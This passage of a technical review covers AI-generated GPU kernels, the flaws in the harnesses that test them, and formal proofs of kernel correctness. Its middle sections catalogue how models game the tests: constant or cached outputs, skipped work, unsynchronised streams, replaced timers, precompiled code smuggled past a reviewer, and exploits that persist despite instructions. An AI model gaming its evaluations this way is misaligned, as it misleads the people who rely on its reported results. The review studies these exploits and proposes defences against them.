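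The 1.13× figure may still be too high, because Hari and colleagues relied on the times Sakana had reported and did not rerun the kernels. A language model reading the code could also miss an indexing error that leaves part of the output unwritten. Anyone who plans to train a model on the archive should first rerun the kernels in a sound harness.

### Checks that would have caught the error

The simplest remedy is to run the generated kernel before the reference, in a fresh process, so that memory doesn't yet contain the correct answer. A harness that must run the reference first can fill the released memory with NaN before it calls the kernel. Any entry the kernel fails to write will then probably be NaN, and the comparison will fail. Either change takes a few lines of code.

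Some sensible tests would not have been enough. Repeating the same call, which exposed Wafer's faulty kernel, can return the same leftover answer every time. Testing more random inputs does not help either if the harness runs the reference on each one just before the kernel, because that leaves the new answer in memory too.

Checking the largest claims against the speed-of-light bound would have flagged them without running a kernel. Multiplying two lower triangular matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 FP32 numbers needs about 23 billion operations, which take at least 0.34 milliseconds on an H100's ordinary cores. A speedup of 147× would therefore require PyTorch to take 50 milliseconds for a full multiplication that those cores can do in about 2. Even with tensor cores, a kernel would need 0.04 milliseconds just to read the two triangles and write the output, so PyTorch would still have to take 5.9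 milliseconds, almost three times the minimum for a full multiplication on ordinary cores.

Instance normalisation is memory-bound, so the claimed 381× speedup can be checked against memory bandwidth. If the data come from main memory, PyTorch's version would have to use only about a quarter of one percent of the chip's peak bandwidth, which is not credible for a library operation on a large input.

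Another easy test, based on Beyer's objection, is to time each record-breaking kernel again with separate code. When two measurements of the same kernel differ by a large factor, at least one is wrong, and publishing the better one is a mistake.

None of these checks would have caught all the weak tasks. The kernel that returns a constant after a softmax over one value is correct on every input, in any order of runs. METR's filters, which were public six days before Sakana's launch, catch that task because its output never changes. The diagonal matrix task passes those numerical filters, so someone has to read the reference code to notice that it does unnecessary work.

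## Detecting kernels that exploit the test

Test exploitation, also called reward hacking, means passing or scoring well on a test without doing the intended computation. It can be unintentional, since a flaw like the one in Sakana's harness also rewards kernels that are simply broken. Better correctness tests and fair timing catch many of these kernels but miss others.

### The output check, the timer and the task's intent

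Classifying exploits by the part of the test they defeat shows which part to repair. The table uses the example layer from the first section, Y = max(0, XW + b).

| Part defeated | Exploit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output check | Constant answer | The test inputs make every entry of XW + b negative, so the kernel just writes zeros |
| Output check | Cached answer | The kernel computes Y on the first call and returns the stored copy on later calls |
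| Output check | Skipped step | The bias b is zero in the test, so the kernel never adds it |
| Output check | Partial computation | The kernel computes 64 of the 512 rows, and the correct values in the others are so small that zeros pass |
| Timer | Work outside the timed interval | The multiplication runs on a second stream, and the timer does not wait for it |
| Task's intent | Library call | The task asks for a new kernel, but the code calls cuBLAS and adds a handwritten kernel that copies the result |

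Returning a cached answer also inflates the measured speedup, since the timed calls do no real work. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups above 1,000× on a fused mixture-of-experts kernel that could return stored outputs after the first iteration. Agarwal and colleagues found a case of partial computation, a softmax kernel with a 283× speedup that wrote only 0.3% of its output. That kernel came from ordinary sampling, with no search or training that rewarded speed.

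*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) describes several timer exploits by agents working on NVIDIA's benchmark. One could easily have been an accident. The code recorded a CUDA graph, but its kernel ran on a stream that the recording did not cover. The kernel ran once during the recording and produced the right output, so the correctness check passed, but each replay in the timing loop did nothing. Other submissions replaced the timing functions, which is hard to do by accident.

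*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes exploits of the third kind. Its first training runs rewarded any correct output from code that contained a Triton kernel. The model learned to compute the result in PyTorch behind a nominal Triton wrapper, or to launch a kernel that only copied values to the output.

### Where legitimate specialisation ends

A kernel written for one shape can be faster for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a GPT-5.5 kernel that fuses a chain of operations over 64 channels and runs 2.2× as fast as PyTorch. Because the loop always runs 64 times, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, which it could not do if the number of channels were unknown. A human CUDA programmer would also write the kernel specifically for 64 channels.

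Under their rule, a kernel may rely on the shapes in the task but not on the values that the test happens to use. The 374× ReLU kernel broke this rule by assuming that its inputs were positive. It has a correct fallback for other shapes, but that doesn't show that its main path is legitimate.

Some kernels are hard to classify as either exploits or valid optimizations. One KernelBench network scales 32 vectors to length 1, joins them and then scales the result to length 1 again. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 always gives a vector of length √32, so Gemini 3 Flash's kernel divides by √32. This is correct unless one of the vectors is zero, which the test inputs never produce. Zhang and colleagues count it as an exploit, but it could equally be a sound simplification that lacks a check for zero vectors. Hari and colleagues reject kernels that transpose a matrix by changing its strides instead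 of moving the data, but acknowledge that some programs could use the result.

Whether a library call is an exploit depends on the task. KernelBench allows a model to leave some operations to PyTorch, whereas Hari and colleagues wanted to measure how well models write new kernels. The iCoder-27B team first banned such delegation in all tasks. The ban rejected valid KernelBench solutions with real speedups, so the team limited it to tasks that prohibit delegation. Benchmark designers should therefore decide whether to allow library calls before anyone generates a kernel.

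### The µCUTLASS audit

In the µCUTLASS study of March 2026, Hari and colleagues checked every attempt after the runs had finished. They used three detectors:

- A speed-of-light check flags any kernel that takes over 10% less time than the bound allows. The bound assumes FP16 arithmetic, so that the check does not flag a kernel just for using lower precision.
- A language-model reviewer reads the code next to the reference implementation and a description of the necessary work, including the number of operations and the bytes to move. It answers "no issues", "minor issues" or "gaming".
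- A library detector reads the profiler's list of kernels that ran, and flags the attempt if every name on the list belongs to a known library.

They accepted attempts with minor issues, such as keeping a copy of the weights or assuming a standard memory layout, because these flaws hardly affect speed. That is reasonable in a study of speed, but a stale copy of the weights would be a serious bug in a training program.

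The filters lowered the mean speedup of GPT-5.2's µCUTLASS kernels from 5.34× to 2.85×, mostly by removing exploits. For GPT-5-mini, library-only solutions alone would have raised the mean from 1.27× to 2.28×. Hari and colleagues suspect that weaker models fall back on PyTorch after failing to write a working kernel. Library-only attempts were also more common on harder tasks. All eight Level 3 tasks had at least one, compared with 12 of the 32 Level 1 tasks.

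GPT-5.2, the stronger model, exploited the test more than GPT-5-mini. Hari and colleagues report 104 to 139 flags per setting for constant or hardcoded outputs alone from GPT-5.2, compared with 50 flags for exploits of every kind from GPT-5-mini with µCUTLASS. The paper's other comparison, 306 exclusions for GPT-5.2 against 113 for GPT-5-mini, is a poor one because only GPT-5.2 was using µCUTLASS and 113 matches GPT-5-mini's count of library-only attempts. All the models came from OpenAI, so the pattern may not hold for other developers' models.

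Once an agent had found an exploit, it did not go back to legitimate methods and often reused the exploit in later attempts, so one exploit could be flagged dozens of times over a task's 40 attempts. Because the audit ran after the search, the agent also used part of its budget on kernels that the filters later discarded. The 2.85× result may therefore understate what GPT-5.2 could have achieved if the detectors had run during the search.

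### Telling the model not to cheat

Hari and colleagues repeated the GPT-5-mini runs with instructions not to use library-only solutions or exploit the test. The table shows the number of flagged attempts before and after this change.

| Setting | Library-only attempts | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 113 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| µCUTLASS | 345 → 51 | 50 → 95 |
| Speed-of-light guidance | 15 → 10 | 3 → 11 |
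| µCUTLASS and guidance | 63 → 26 | 35 → 19 |

The instruction about libraries worked fairly well, cutting the total from 536 to 95. Exploits fell in two settings but rose in the other two, and their total increased from 97 to 126.

The experiment shows that a prompt cannot replace a detector, but the rise from 50 to 95 doesn't prove that the instructions backfired. Each setting had one run with the instructions and one without, and inheritance makes the counts jump. The counting rule may also have contributed to the rise. An attempt that was both library-only and an exploit counted as library-only, so when library-only attempts fell, more attempts could count as exploits.

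Systems differ in how much they rely on instructions to stop agents from exploiting the test. The kernel-writing system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) includes such instructions, but the paper does not count them as enforcement. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* responded to its false 1,000× speedups by putting rules in every agent's first prompt, and no human reviewed the kernel code. Prompt rules without human review are weak protection if the harness still accepts a stored answer.

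### What each detector misses

The speed-of-light check rarely flagged a kernel in the audit because most exploits are not fast enough to beat the bound. On the 59 tasks, a kernel running exactly at the FP16 bound would be 7.46× as fast as PyTorch on average. With the 10% margin, a kernel on a typical task must be about 8.3× as fast as PyTorch before the check flags it, so one that skips half the work and runs three times as fast as PyTorch will pass.

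Of the two faulty softmax kernels that Agarwal and colleagues found, one had a physically impossible speedup of 283×, so they investigated it. The other, which applied softmax in chunks, had a believable speedup of 1.74×, so its speed raised no suspicion.

The check can also flag a legitimate kernel. Lin and colleagues note that their tool calculates the bound only from the shapes of the data, so it can miss savings that depend on the values. They treat a time below the bound as a reason to examine both the kernel and the bound.

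One trivial handwritten kernel is enough to satisfy the library detector. Dr. Kernel measures the generated code's share of GPU time, which catches many of these cases, but a kernel that wastes time copying data can still have a large share.

A language-model reviewer can recognise an exploit that nobody has listed, which the other two detectors can do only indirectly. But it can miss a wrong index in a long kernel, and it can assess only code it can read. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried precompiled machine code as encoded text and loaded it at run time. A harness can reject such submissions and compile everything from source.

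### How often reviewers are wrong

The most useful figures for kernels come from Zhang and colleagues' review of 453 fast kernels. Its two reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, worked separately.

| Verdict | Kernels | What the flags turned out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 6 | 4 exploits, 2 legitimate specialisations |
| Flagged by Claude only | 8 | Incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions |
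| Flagged by GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences in edge cases, such as the handling of NaN |
| Flagged by neither | 405 | |

The two false alarms among the joint flags were kernels with a fixed loop length, including the one for 64 channels. The reviewers' instructions probably caused these errors by asking whether the kernel would be correct beyond the specific shapes in the test. A reviewer told that the shape is fixed should make this mistake less often.

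Zhang and colleagues estimated how many exploits remained by counting only the kernels that both reviewers flagged. This excluded GPT-5.5's many debatable flags, but it also excluded eight kernels that only Claude flagged, which they described as wrong but happening to fall within the tolerance. On that reading, 12 of Claude's 14 flags pointed to a real fault. Someone choosing kernels to use should look at every flag from either reviewer. The audit gives no rate of missed exploits, because people checked only the flagged kernels and not the 405 others.

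Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested two models as reviewers on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a small set of deliberately hard cases, people confirmed only 18 of the 23 verdicts on which the models agreed. Reviewers would do better on ordinary cases.

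*hacktrace* (2026) reports better results on code generation in general. An annotator who could not see the model's labels disagreed with 9 of the 305. In two of those nine, the model had wrongly flagged a program for returning a constant that was the correct answer for every input. A model could make the same mistake on the KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero.

### How common exploits are

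Published rates of exploits vary with what the researchers count. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the four confirmed exploits made up 0.9% of the fast kernels. However, hidden tests had already removed the most obvious exploits, and the models had received no feedback between attempts. An agent that sees its score after each attempt has many more chances to find a flaw in the test.

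Papers from the second half of 2026 mostly describe exploits without counting them. The two false softmax kernels were among 879 evaluations that Agarwal and colleagues published in September. This suggests a low rate of exploits for models that are not searching for speed, but provides little evidence about agents that are.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pass a KernelBench task without solving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. Because the models were told to exploit the harness, these figures measure how weak it is, not how often the models would cheat unprompted.

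### Withholding the test inputs

KernelBench's prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, so the model can see, for example, that the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. For the four tasks with confirmed exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed this function and gave the model only the reference code and a general description of each input's dimensions, and the shortcuts did not reappear.

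The argument for withholding inputs is strong, since a model cannot tailor a shortcut to values it does not know. The experiment adds only modest support, because at least one of the four kernels seems to contain an ordinary indexing error, which generating a new kernel could have removed by chance.

Withholding everything also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues hid the exact dimensions as well as the values, and without the dimensions a model could not have written the loop for 64 channels. It would be better to state the exact shapes and number formats and withhold only the values, along with any guarantee about their range that would not hold in the real program. The hidden tests should follow the same description. For most KernelBench tasks, somebody would have to write these descriptions by hand, which is why the experiment covered only four tasks.

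### A defence in order

Generated code should first be isolated in its own process, without access to the reference output or the timing program, because no later check is reliable if the code can change the harness. The November harness keeps the reference output in memory until the comparison is finished, so a new kernel cannot receive that memory with the answer still in it. Lin and colleagues also check that the timing functions are unchanged, watch for extra threads and wait for all GPU work to finish. They ban additional streams, which blocks some exploits but also some legitimate optimisations. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the harness can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

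*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the kernel in a real serving framework, while separate processes measure response times and the model's accuracy. Any work the kernel runs on a hidden stream then either delays the response or corrupts the output. However, a good kernel for a minor operation may hardly change the total time.

Developers can also attack their own harness before relying on it. Zhong and colleagues automate this with one agent that looks for exploits and another that patches the harness, then check that a legitimate solution still passes. The attacker works better if it can read the harness. With the source code, it achieved a reported speedup of 93,862× by slowing the reference down instead of speeding the kernel up. No agent found this exploit in 49 attempts without the source code. After the patches, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, and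 the success rates of the two stronger models also fell to 0%. However, one patch blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code. Zhong and colleagues had tested the patches only against the reference solution, which does not use that function. Testing against a varied set of legitimate kernels would have revealed the problem.

The next step is to hide and vary the inputs. Lin and colleagues test each kernel on several random inputs and copy the input to a new memory address for every timed run, so that the kernel cannot use the address to look up a stored answer. Using new values for every timed run would be safer still. The harness can generate them before the timer starts and afterwards check the output of a randomly chosen timed run.

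Comparing each measured time with the speed-of-light bound then takes almost no effort and can expose a kernel that passed the other checks, as Wafer's kernel did.

Code review should start with automatic checks that take little compute. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* combines a language-model reviewer with reachability analysis, which checks whether the program can ever reach its kernel. This catches a common trick listed by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, a CUDA kernel that the code never calls. The reviewer's instructions should state which shapes are fixed and whether library calls are allowed. In a search, the review has to happen before a kernel enters the archive, or later attempts will copy its exploits. In training, the iCoder-27B team gives a detected exploit no reward, because the model could still gain from cheating if it only lost part of the reward.

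Finally, someone should read the fastest kernels. The Stanford lab recommends this even after all the automatic checks, since new exploits keep appearing and are often harder to detect than the old ones. The reviewer can look for a missing required operation, an input that never affects the output, data that survives from one call to the next, and a special branch for the exact test case. Reading a few randomly chosen kernels with ordinary speedups also helps, because those can be wrong too.

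## Proving a kernel correct

A test runs a kernel on some inputs, while a proof shows that a statement about the kernel holds for every input in a stated range. A computer can check each step of the proof. Tests cannot come close to covering all the inputs in such a range, since even a kernel that adds four 32-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them. A test also covers only the order in which the threads ran, while a proof can cover every order the hardware allows.

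### Four properties of a short kernel

The following kernel adds up four numbers stored in the array x in shared memory. A block of four threads runs it, and t is each thread's index.

```
if (t < 2) x[t] = x[t] + x[t + 2];
barrier();
if (t == 0) y = x[0] + x[1];
```

Thread 0 adds x[2] to x[0] while thread 1 adds x[3] to x[1]. The barrier makes the threads wait for one another, and then thread 0 adds the two partial sums. A verifier can try to prove several separate things about this code:

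- Equivalence means that y equals the reference's output for every input.
- Race freedom means that no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes between the same two barriers. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read x[1] before thread 1 has updated it, and the sum would lack x[3].
- Memory safety means that every access stays inside the memory set aside for it. If x had room for only three numbers, thread 1 would read past the end.
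- Termination means that the kernel always finishes. If the barrier were inside the first "if", threads 0 and 1 might wait forever for the other two.

A proof of one property says nothing about the others, so a claim that a kernel is "verified" should state which ones it covers.

### Equal on paper, different on a GPU

Suppose the reference adds four numbers from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and the kernel computes (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃). The difference between the two formulas simplifies to zero, so they are equal for all real numbers.

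GPUs, however, round the results of floating-point arithmetic. When adding 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 in FP32, the reference loses the first 1 to rounding and returns 1. The kernel cancels the large numbers first and returns 2, the right answer. A verifier that works in exact arithmetic accepts the kernel, but one that requires identical floating-point results rejects it, even though the kernel is more accurate than the reference here.

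A third option is to prove a limit on the rounding error. However, the classical limit from the section on testing, n × u × Σ|xᵢ|, guarantees only that the result lies within about 48 of the true sum, which is 2. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* also objects to worst-case limits in general, because contrived inputs make them so large that they are of little use.

Proofs therefore usually assume exact arithmetic, but this hides serious faults. The one-pass variance formula that broke LayerNorm in the testing section is mathematically equal to the safe formula, so such a proof would accept it. It would also accept a softmax that does not first subtract the largest input, even though that softmax overflows in FP32 once an input exceeds about 88.

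### Checking GPU assembly

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* introduces Volta, a tool that compares two kernels written in PTX. It runs each kernel with symbols instead of numbers, taking one thread at a time up to the next barrier and recording which threads touch each memory location. If it finds no race, it produces a formula for every output and checks that the difference between the two kernels' formulas is zero. Running the threads in one order is enough because, as the paper proves, every other order gives the same formulas when there is no race.

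The researchers tried Volta on seven summation kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial, each faster than the one before. Volta proved the first four equivalent within milliseconds and rejected the last three because it found data races. Those three rely on the threads of a warp staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

Volta can also verify larger kernels written by AI. It took 46 seconds to verify the convolution from Stanford's 2025 search and 42 to 53 seconds for each of three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code. Hand-written attention kernels in the style of FlashAttention took about 160 seconds.

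The convolution result has two gaps. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as having no effect, so the proof doesn't cover the switch to FP16 that gave this kernel its largest early gain. Volta also checks only the first thread block, on the assumption that the rest behave the same way. Along one side of this convolution, the last block fills only 36 of its 128 positions, and errors are common in partly filled blocks.

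The tool works only if all sizes, branches and memory addresses are known in advance. It does not support square roots, so it cannot handle most normalisation kernels. The reference also has to be a low-level kernel, so someone must first write one and make sure it is correct.

### How LARK works

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) compares the kernel with the PyTorch task itself. The system uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Language models write the proofs, and if a model makes a mistake, the proof fails instead of establishing a false theorem.

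The researchers fix most of what the proof assumes before they see a kernel:

- A model of the GPU describes each thread's registers and position in the program, the levels of memory, and the number of threads. Numbers in this model are exact.
- A table gives the meaning of each GPU operation. The team compared every definition with a real GPU on random values, which exposed one error: the table had eˣ for an instruction that computes 2ˣ.
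- The PyTorch task becomes a Lean function from input tensors to output tensors. An agent writes this function, and the system tests it against PyTorch on random inputs.
- The task also specifies where the inputs and outputs lie in memory and how the program launches the kernel.

An ordinary program translates the kernel's text into a list of operations. A second, much smaller program converts the list back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. This check catches most translation errors and means people need to trust only the smaller program.

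The theorem to prove is then roughly that, for every input and every state of memory that holds this input in the right place, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the task's answer in the output region. Because the theorem covers every such state, it cannot hold for a kernel that writes nothing and relies on an old answer in its output memory, as in Sakana's harness.

The proof has three stages:

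1. LARK proves race freedom. For each phase between barriers, it works out which locations each thread reads and writes and shows that no thread's writes overlap with another's accesses. In the summation kernel's first phase, thread 0 uses x[0] and x[2] and thread 1 uses x[1] and x[3], so they cannot conflict.
2. A model groups the hundreds of low-level operations into larger steps and loops, and proves that the grouped version does the same as the original.
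3. A model proves that the grouped version computes the PyTorch function. For a matrix multiplication that handles 16 columns per round, it would show that after k rounds each running total covers the first 16k products, and then that the last round completes the sum.

If Lean rejects a proof, its error messages go back to the model, which tries again.

LARK rejects a kernel if the kernel uses an operation outside the table, if no one can prove that it is free of races, or if the model runs out of attempts or money. A rejected kernel may still be correct.

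### What LARK accepted, and the cost

The experiments used tasks from KernelCraft, a benchmark of GPU kernel writing. Level 1 has twelve single operations, such as ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication, which the team tested in PTX, CUDA and HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA). Level 2 has five fused operations, including FlashAttention, which it tested only in PTX. For each task and language, every model had to verify the same kernel.

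| Model | Level 1, PTX | Level 1, CUDA | Level 1, HIP | Level 2, PTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 5 of 5 |

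The two weakest models proved only the elementwise kernels, in which each output depends on a single input. No model proved the depthwise convolution in any language, and only GLM 5.3 proved the batched matrix multiplication, in HIP. These failures reflect the difficulty of the proofs, since none exposed a faulty kernel.

On PTX and CUDA, GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per successful proof, roughly fifteen times the cost of generating a kernel in Sakana's September 2025 search. Opus 5.5 processed an average of 107 million input tokens per fused kernel, mostly because each attempt resends the earlier conversation. Adding CUDA to the original PTX version of the system took up to 39 person-days.

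Zhang, Nie and colleagues also made 42 small harmful changes to verified kernels, such as removing a barrier or altering a loop limit, and LARK rejected all of them. This alone is weak evidence, because a system that rejected every kernel would get the same result. LARK also located a specific fault in most cases, which is more informative. But its diagnosis, which plays no part in the proof, can be wrong. In other runs, LARK diagnosed faults in three correct kernels, and a second model overruled it each time.

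The last experiment used ten kernels from open-source projects such as vLLM and SGLang. LARK verified nine and found a race in the tenth, a softmax kernel from the training program llm.c. One of its threads reads an output entry that another thread may be writing, then discards the value, so comparing outputs could not reveal the race. LARK verified the kernel after a one-line change removed the race.

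The team rewrote all ten kernels to fit the system, so they differ from the versions people run. For eight of the nine verified kernels, the rewrite changed what the code does. For example, vLLM's AWQ kernel multiplies matrices with 4-bit weights, but the verified version stores the weights in FP16 and omits the step that unpacks them. Unpacking is the main reason for having a special kernel, so the proof doesn't cover an important part of the original.

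### ProofWright and VerCors

LARK models memory as unbounded, so its theorem can hold even if a kernel writes past the end of an array. Systems built on VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, do prove memory safety, using permissions. Each memory location has a total permission of 1. A thread needs all of it to write and any fraction of it to read, and VerCors checks that the total never exceeds 1. In the summation kernel, thread 1 holds the full permission for x[1] until the barrier, then transfers it to thread 0.

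Annotating the code with these permissions is slow and takes expertise. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) gives this job to a language model, which learns from VerCors's error messages. On 100 AI-written kernels for KernelBench's Level 1, the system proved memory safety and race freedom for 74, in about three minutes each. Proofs for another 17 failed because the automatic solver behind VerCors is unstable, and a trivial change to the code may stop it from finding a proof. The model could not find suitable annotations for the remaining nine.

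An example from Chatterjee and colleagues shows why a proof should state which block sizes it covers. A sigmoid kernel by GPT-4.1 handles four numbers per thread and has a separate loop for any left over. They report that several blocks can write the same leftover entries, and that neither tests nor NVIDIA's race checker detected this. In the printed code, it can happen only if a block has one or two threads. With a more usual 256, only the first block enters the loop. A proof for all block sizes must therefore fail, but one limited to blocks of at least three threads could still be valid.

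ProofWright proved equivalence for only 14 of the 100 kernels. All 14 were elementwise, with one output per thread. ProofWright could not handle sums, pooling or anything else that combines results across threads or loop iterations.

Part of its translation is also fragile. ProofWright first proves that a formula matches the PyTorch operation, and then a language model rewrites the formula as an annotation for VerCors. In the paper's ReLU example, the proof uses the correct formula, (x + |x|) ÷ 2, but the printed annotation and kernel both have x + |x| ÷ 2, which returns 3 when x is 2. The correct result is 2. VerCors would accept this kernel because it matches its annotation. This may be only a slip in the paper, since the researchers checked the annotations by hand, but a proof cannot catch this kind of error if a model writes the statement to be proved.

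### Proofs in floating-point arithmetic

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) replaced this step with fixed programs that translate both the PyTorch task and the CUDA kernel into Lean. The system then proves the two equivalent in FP32 arithmetic, including rounding. A separate tool, VerCors, proves memory safety and race freedom.

Implementations of functions such as the exponential differ in the last digits of their results, so the system leaves the exponential undefined and uses the same symbol for it in the task and the kernel. The proof then holds for any implementation of the exponential, provided that the task and the kernel use the same one. When GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's faster, less accurate version in one kernel, the system gave that version a different symbol and the proof failed.

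Browne and colleagues tested 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five valid attempts each.

| Model | Equivalent | Safe and race-free | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Opus 5's whole run took about nine hours, or 18 minutes per task, and needed no GPU. Safety was the harder part for this model, often because the annotations omitted a fact VerCors needed. One matrix multiplication was safe from the start, but VerCors accepted it only after Opus 5 stated the array sizes.

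The floating-point check is very strict. In Opus 5's kernel for a fused layer much like the one in the first section, ReLU returned −0 for an input of −0, where the task gives +0. The two zeros compare as equal, so ordinary tests would not detect the difference, and few users would care. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax failed all five times for a more important reason. It used CUDA's maximum function, which drops NaN values that PyTorch would pass on.

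This strictness also excludes most fast kernels. The order of addition is part of the statement to be proved, so the system would reject the four-number kernel above if the task added from left to right. Fast kernels split sums among threads or use tensor cores, both of which change the order. PyTorch's own library kernels also change the order, so a kernel that passes may still differ from PyTorch in the last digits. Browne and colleagues did not aim for speed, and their results are best seen as evidence about simple kernels.

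All four systems check for races. They differ in other ways:

| System | Kernel compared with | Arithmetic | Checks memory bounds | Equivalence proved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Another PTX kernel | Exact | Yes, in the first block | Sums, matrix multiplication, convolution, attention |
| ProofWright | PyTorch task | Exact | Yes | 14 of 100 kernels, all elementwise |
| Lean with VerCors | PyTorch task | FP32 | Yes | 30 of 30 tasks with Opus 5 |
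| LARK | PyTorch task | Exact | No | 10 of 12 single and 5 of 5 fused operations in PTX, with the best model tested |

### What remains to be trusted

Every proof is about a description of the kernel, so it applies to the kernel itself only if the description is accurate. Browne and colleagues' translator turns the parallel CUDA code into a sequential program, but nobody has proved the translator correct. They also trust the answers of an automatic solver. LARK's conversion back to text is a better safeguard, but its users still have to trust the table of operations, which the team has tested but not proved correct.

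The specification can be wrong too. An agent writes LARK's Lean version of the PyTorch task, and only random tests check it. Even a specification that matches the task exactly will share its faults. Some KernelBench tasks always produce zeros, so a kernel that just writes zeros is provably equivalent to them.

A proof about CUDA code assumes that NVIDIA's compiler translates it faithfully into machine code and that the chip runs that machine code correctly. A proof about PTX, the compiler's intermediate code, avoids the first step of that translation but still relies on the step from PTX to machine code. A proof about the kernel also doesn't cover the Python code that launches it. Even if the kernel is proved correct, the program can give wrong results if the Python code stores the first answer and returns it on later calls, or launches the kernel before its input is ready.

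None of these proofs covers speed. On average, LARK's verified PTX kernels ran 5.5× as fast as eager mode on an H100, 2.6× as fast as torch.compile and 1.46× as fast as the best vendor library. Those figures come from ordinary timing and need the same scrutiny as any other timing results. The kernels take only 2 to 11 microseconds each, so launch overhead may account for much of the gain over eager mode.

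### Proof or more testing

Proofs are most useful for races and memory errors, which tests often miss because they depend on timing or an unusual input size. *Measuring the Checker* found that KernelBench's test missed synchronisation faults about three times as often as ordinary arithmetic faults. ProofWright's safety proofs took about three minutes and no GPU time, so they are worth adding to a test suite wherever VerCors can handle the code.

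The case for proving equivalence is weaker. In the same study, KernelBench's test missed most precision faults, but a proof in exact arithmetic would miss all of them, so catching them requires better numerical tests. A proof can also detect differences too small to matter to users. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja and St. John, 2026) proved 16 KernelBench kernels equivalent and confirmed bugs in two others that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a shortened constant, which caused an error about a hundred times smaller than a typical tolerance.

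It makes sense to test first and attempt a proof only for the few kernels intended for wide use. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend this order, which avoids spending $73 on a kernel that a test could reject in seconds. An exact proof and a careful numerical test also complement each other, because the proof covers logic errors on all inputs and the test covers rounding on typical ones.

For a kernel that will run on thousands of GPUs, $73 is negligible. The bigger obstacle is that verifiers support a limited range of instructions. LARK rejects kernels that use asynchronous copies, BF16, 8-bit formats, or the newer tensor-core instructions of Hopper and Blackwell. VerCors does not support tensor cores. Costa and colleagues met a similar limit when they required proofs for their generated PTX. Until verifiers support these instructions, developers of the fastest kernels will have to rely mainly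 on tests.

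## Generated kernels in use at Google, Meta and other developers

Google and Meta use AI-generated kernel code to train and run their own models, and both have published the gains. These figures avoid some of the problems with benchmarks because the inputs are real and the baseline is code the company already used. But outsiders can rarely repeat the measurements, so it matters what each company compared and how it checked the results.

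### AlphaEvolve and the choice of tile sizes

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves programs by evolutionary search. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. Gemini Flash, a fast model, proposes many changes, and the stronger Gemini Pro adds higher-quality ones.

As in Sakana AI's evolutionary search, later prompts include some of the best earlier candidates. The database that stores them has to preserve some variety, or the search would keep refining one design. According to the white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the database combines ideas from two older methods. Island models let several populations evolve separately, while MAP-Elites sorts programs by features and keeps the best one of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026),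 which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features.

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result involved a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google already had for training Gemini on TPUs, its own AI chips. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the kernel's tile sizes from the shapes of the matrices, rather than writing a new kernel.

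The example layer from the first section shows why one tile size does not suit every shape. On an H100, tiles of 128 × 128 divide the output for a batch of 512 into 128 blocks, so each of the 132 SMs gets at most one. A batch of 640 produces 160 blocks, so at least 28 SMs have to compute two each while most of the others finish early, and the multiplication takes about twice as long for 25% more work. Tiles of 128 × 160 would produce 130 blocks, each 25% larger, but no SM would need to compute two, so the multiplication would run about 1.6× as fast. This estimate ignores data movement. TPUs are built differently, but their tile sizes also have to suit the shape and the chip.

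Engineers usually choose tile sizes either by timing many sizes for each shape, which interrupts research whenever a shape changes, or by writing a rule by hand. A good rule has to account for the chip's matrix units, its memory capacity, the operations fused into the kernel and the memory needs of the surrounding code.

Google collected real input shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of them during the search and scored candidate rules by their running time on real TPUs. Google kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The rule that AlphaEvolve found made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' existing rule, and Google put it into production. The white paper does not specify whether the 23% was measured on the held-out shapes alone. It estimates that the search replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments,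 but the announcement gives the engineering time as "weeks".

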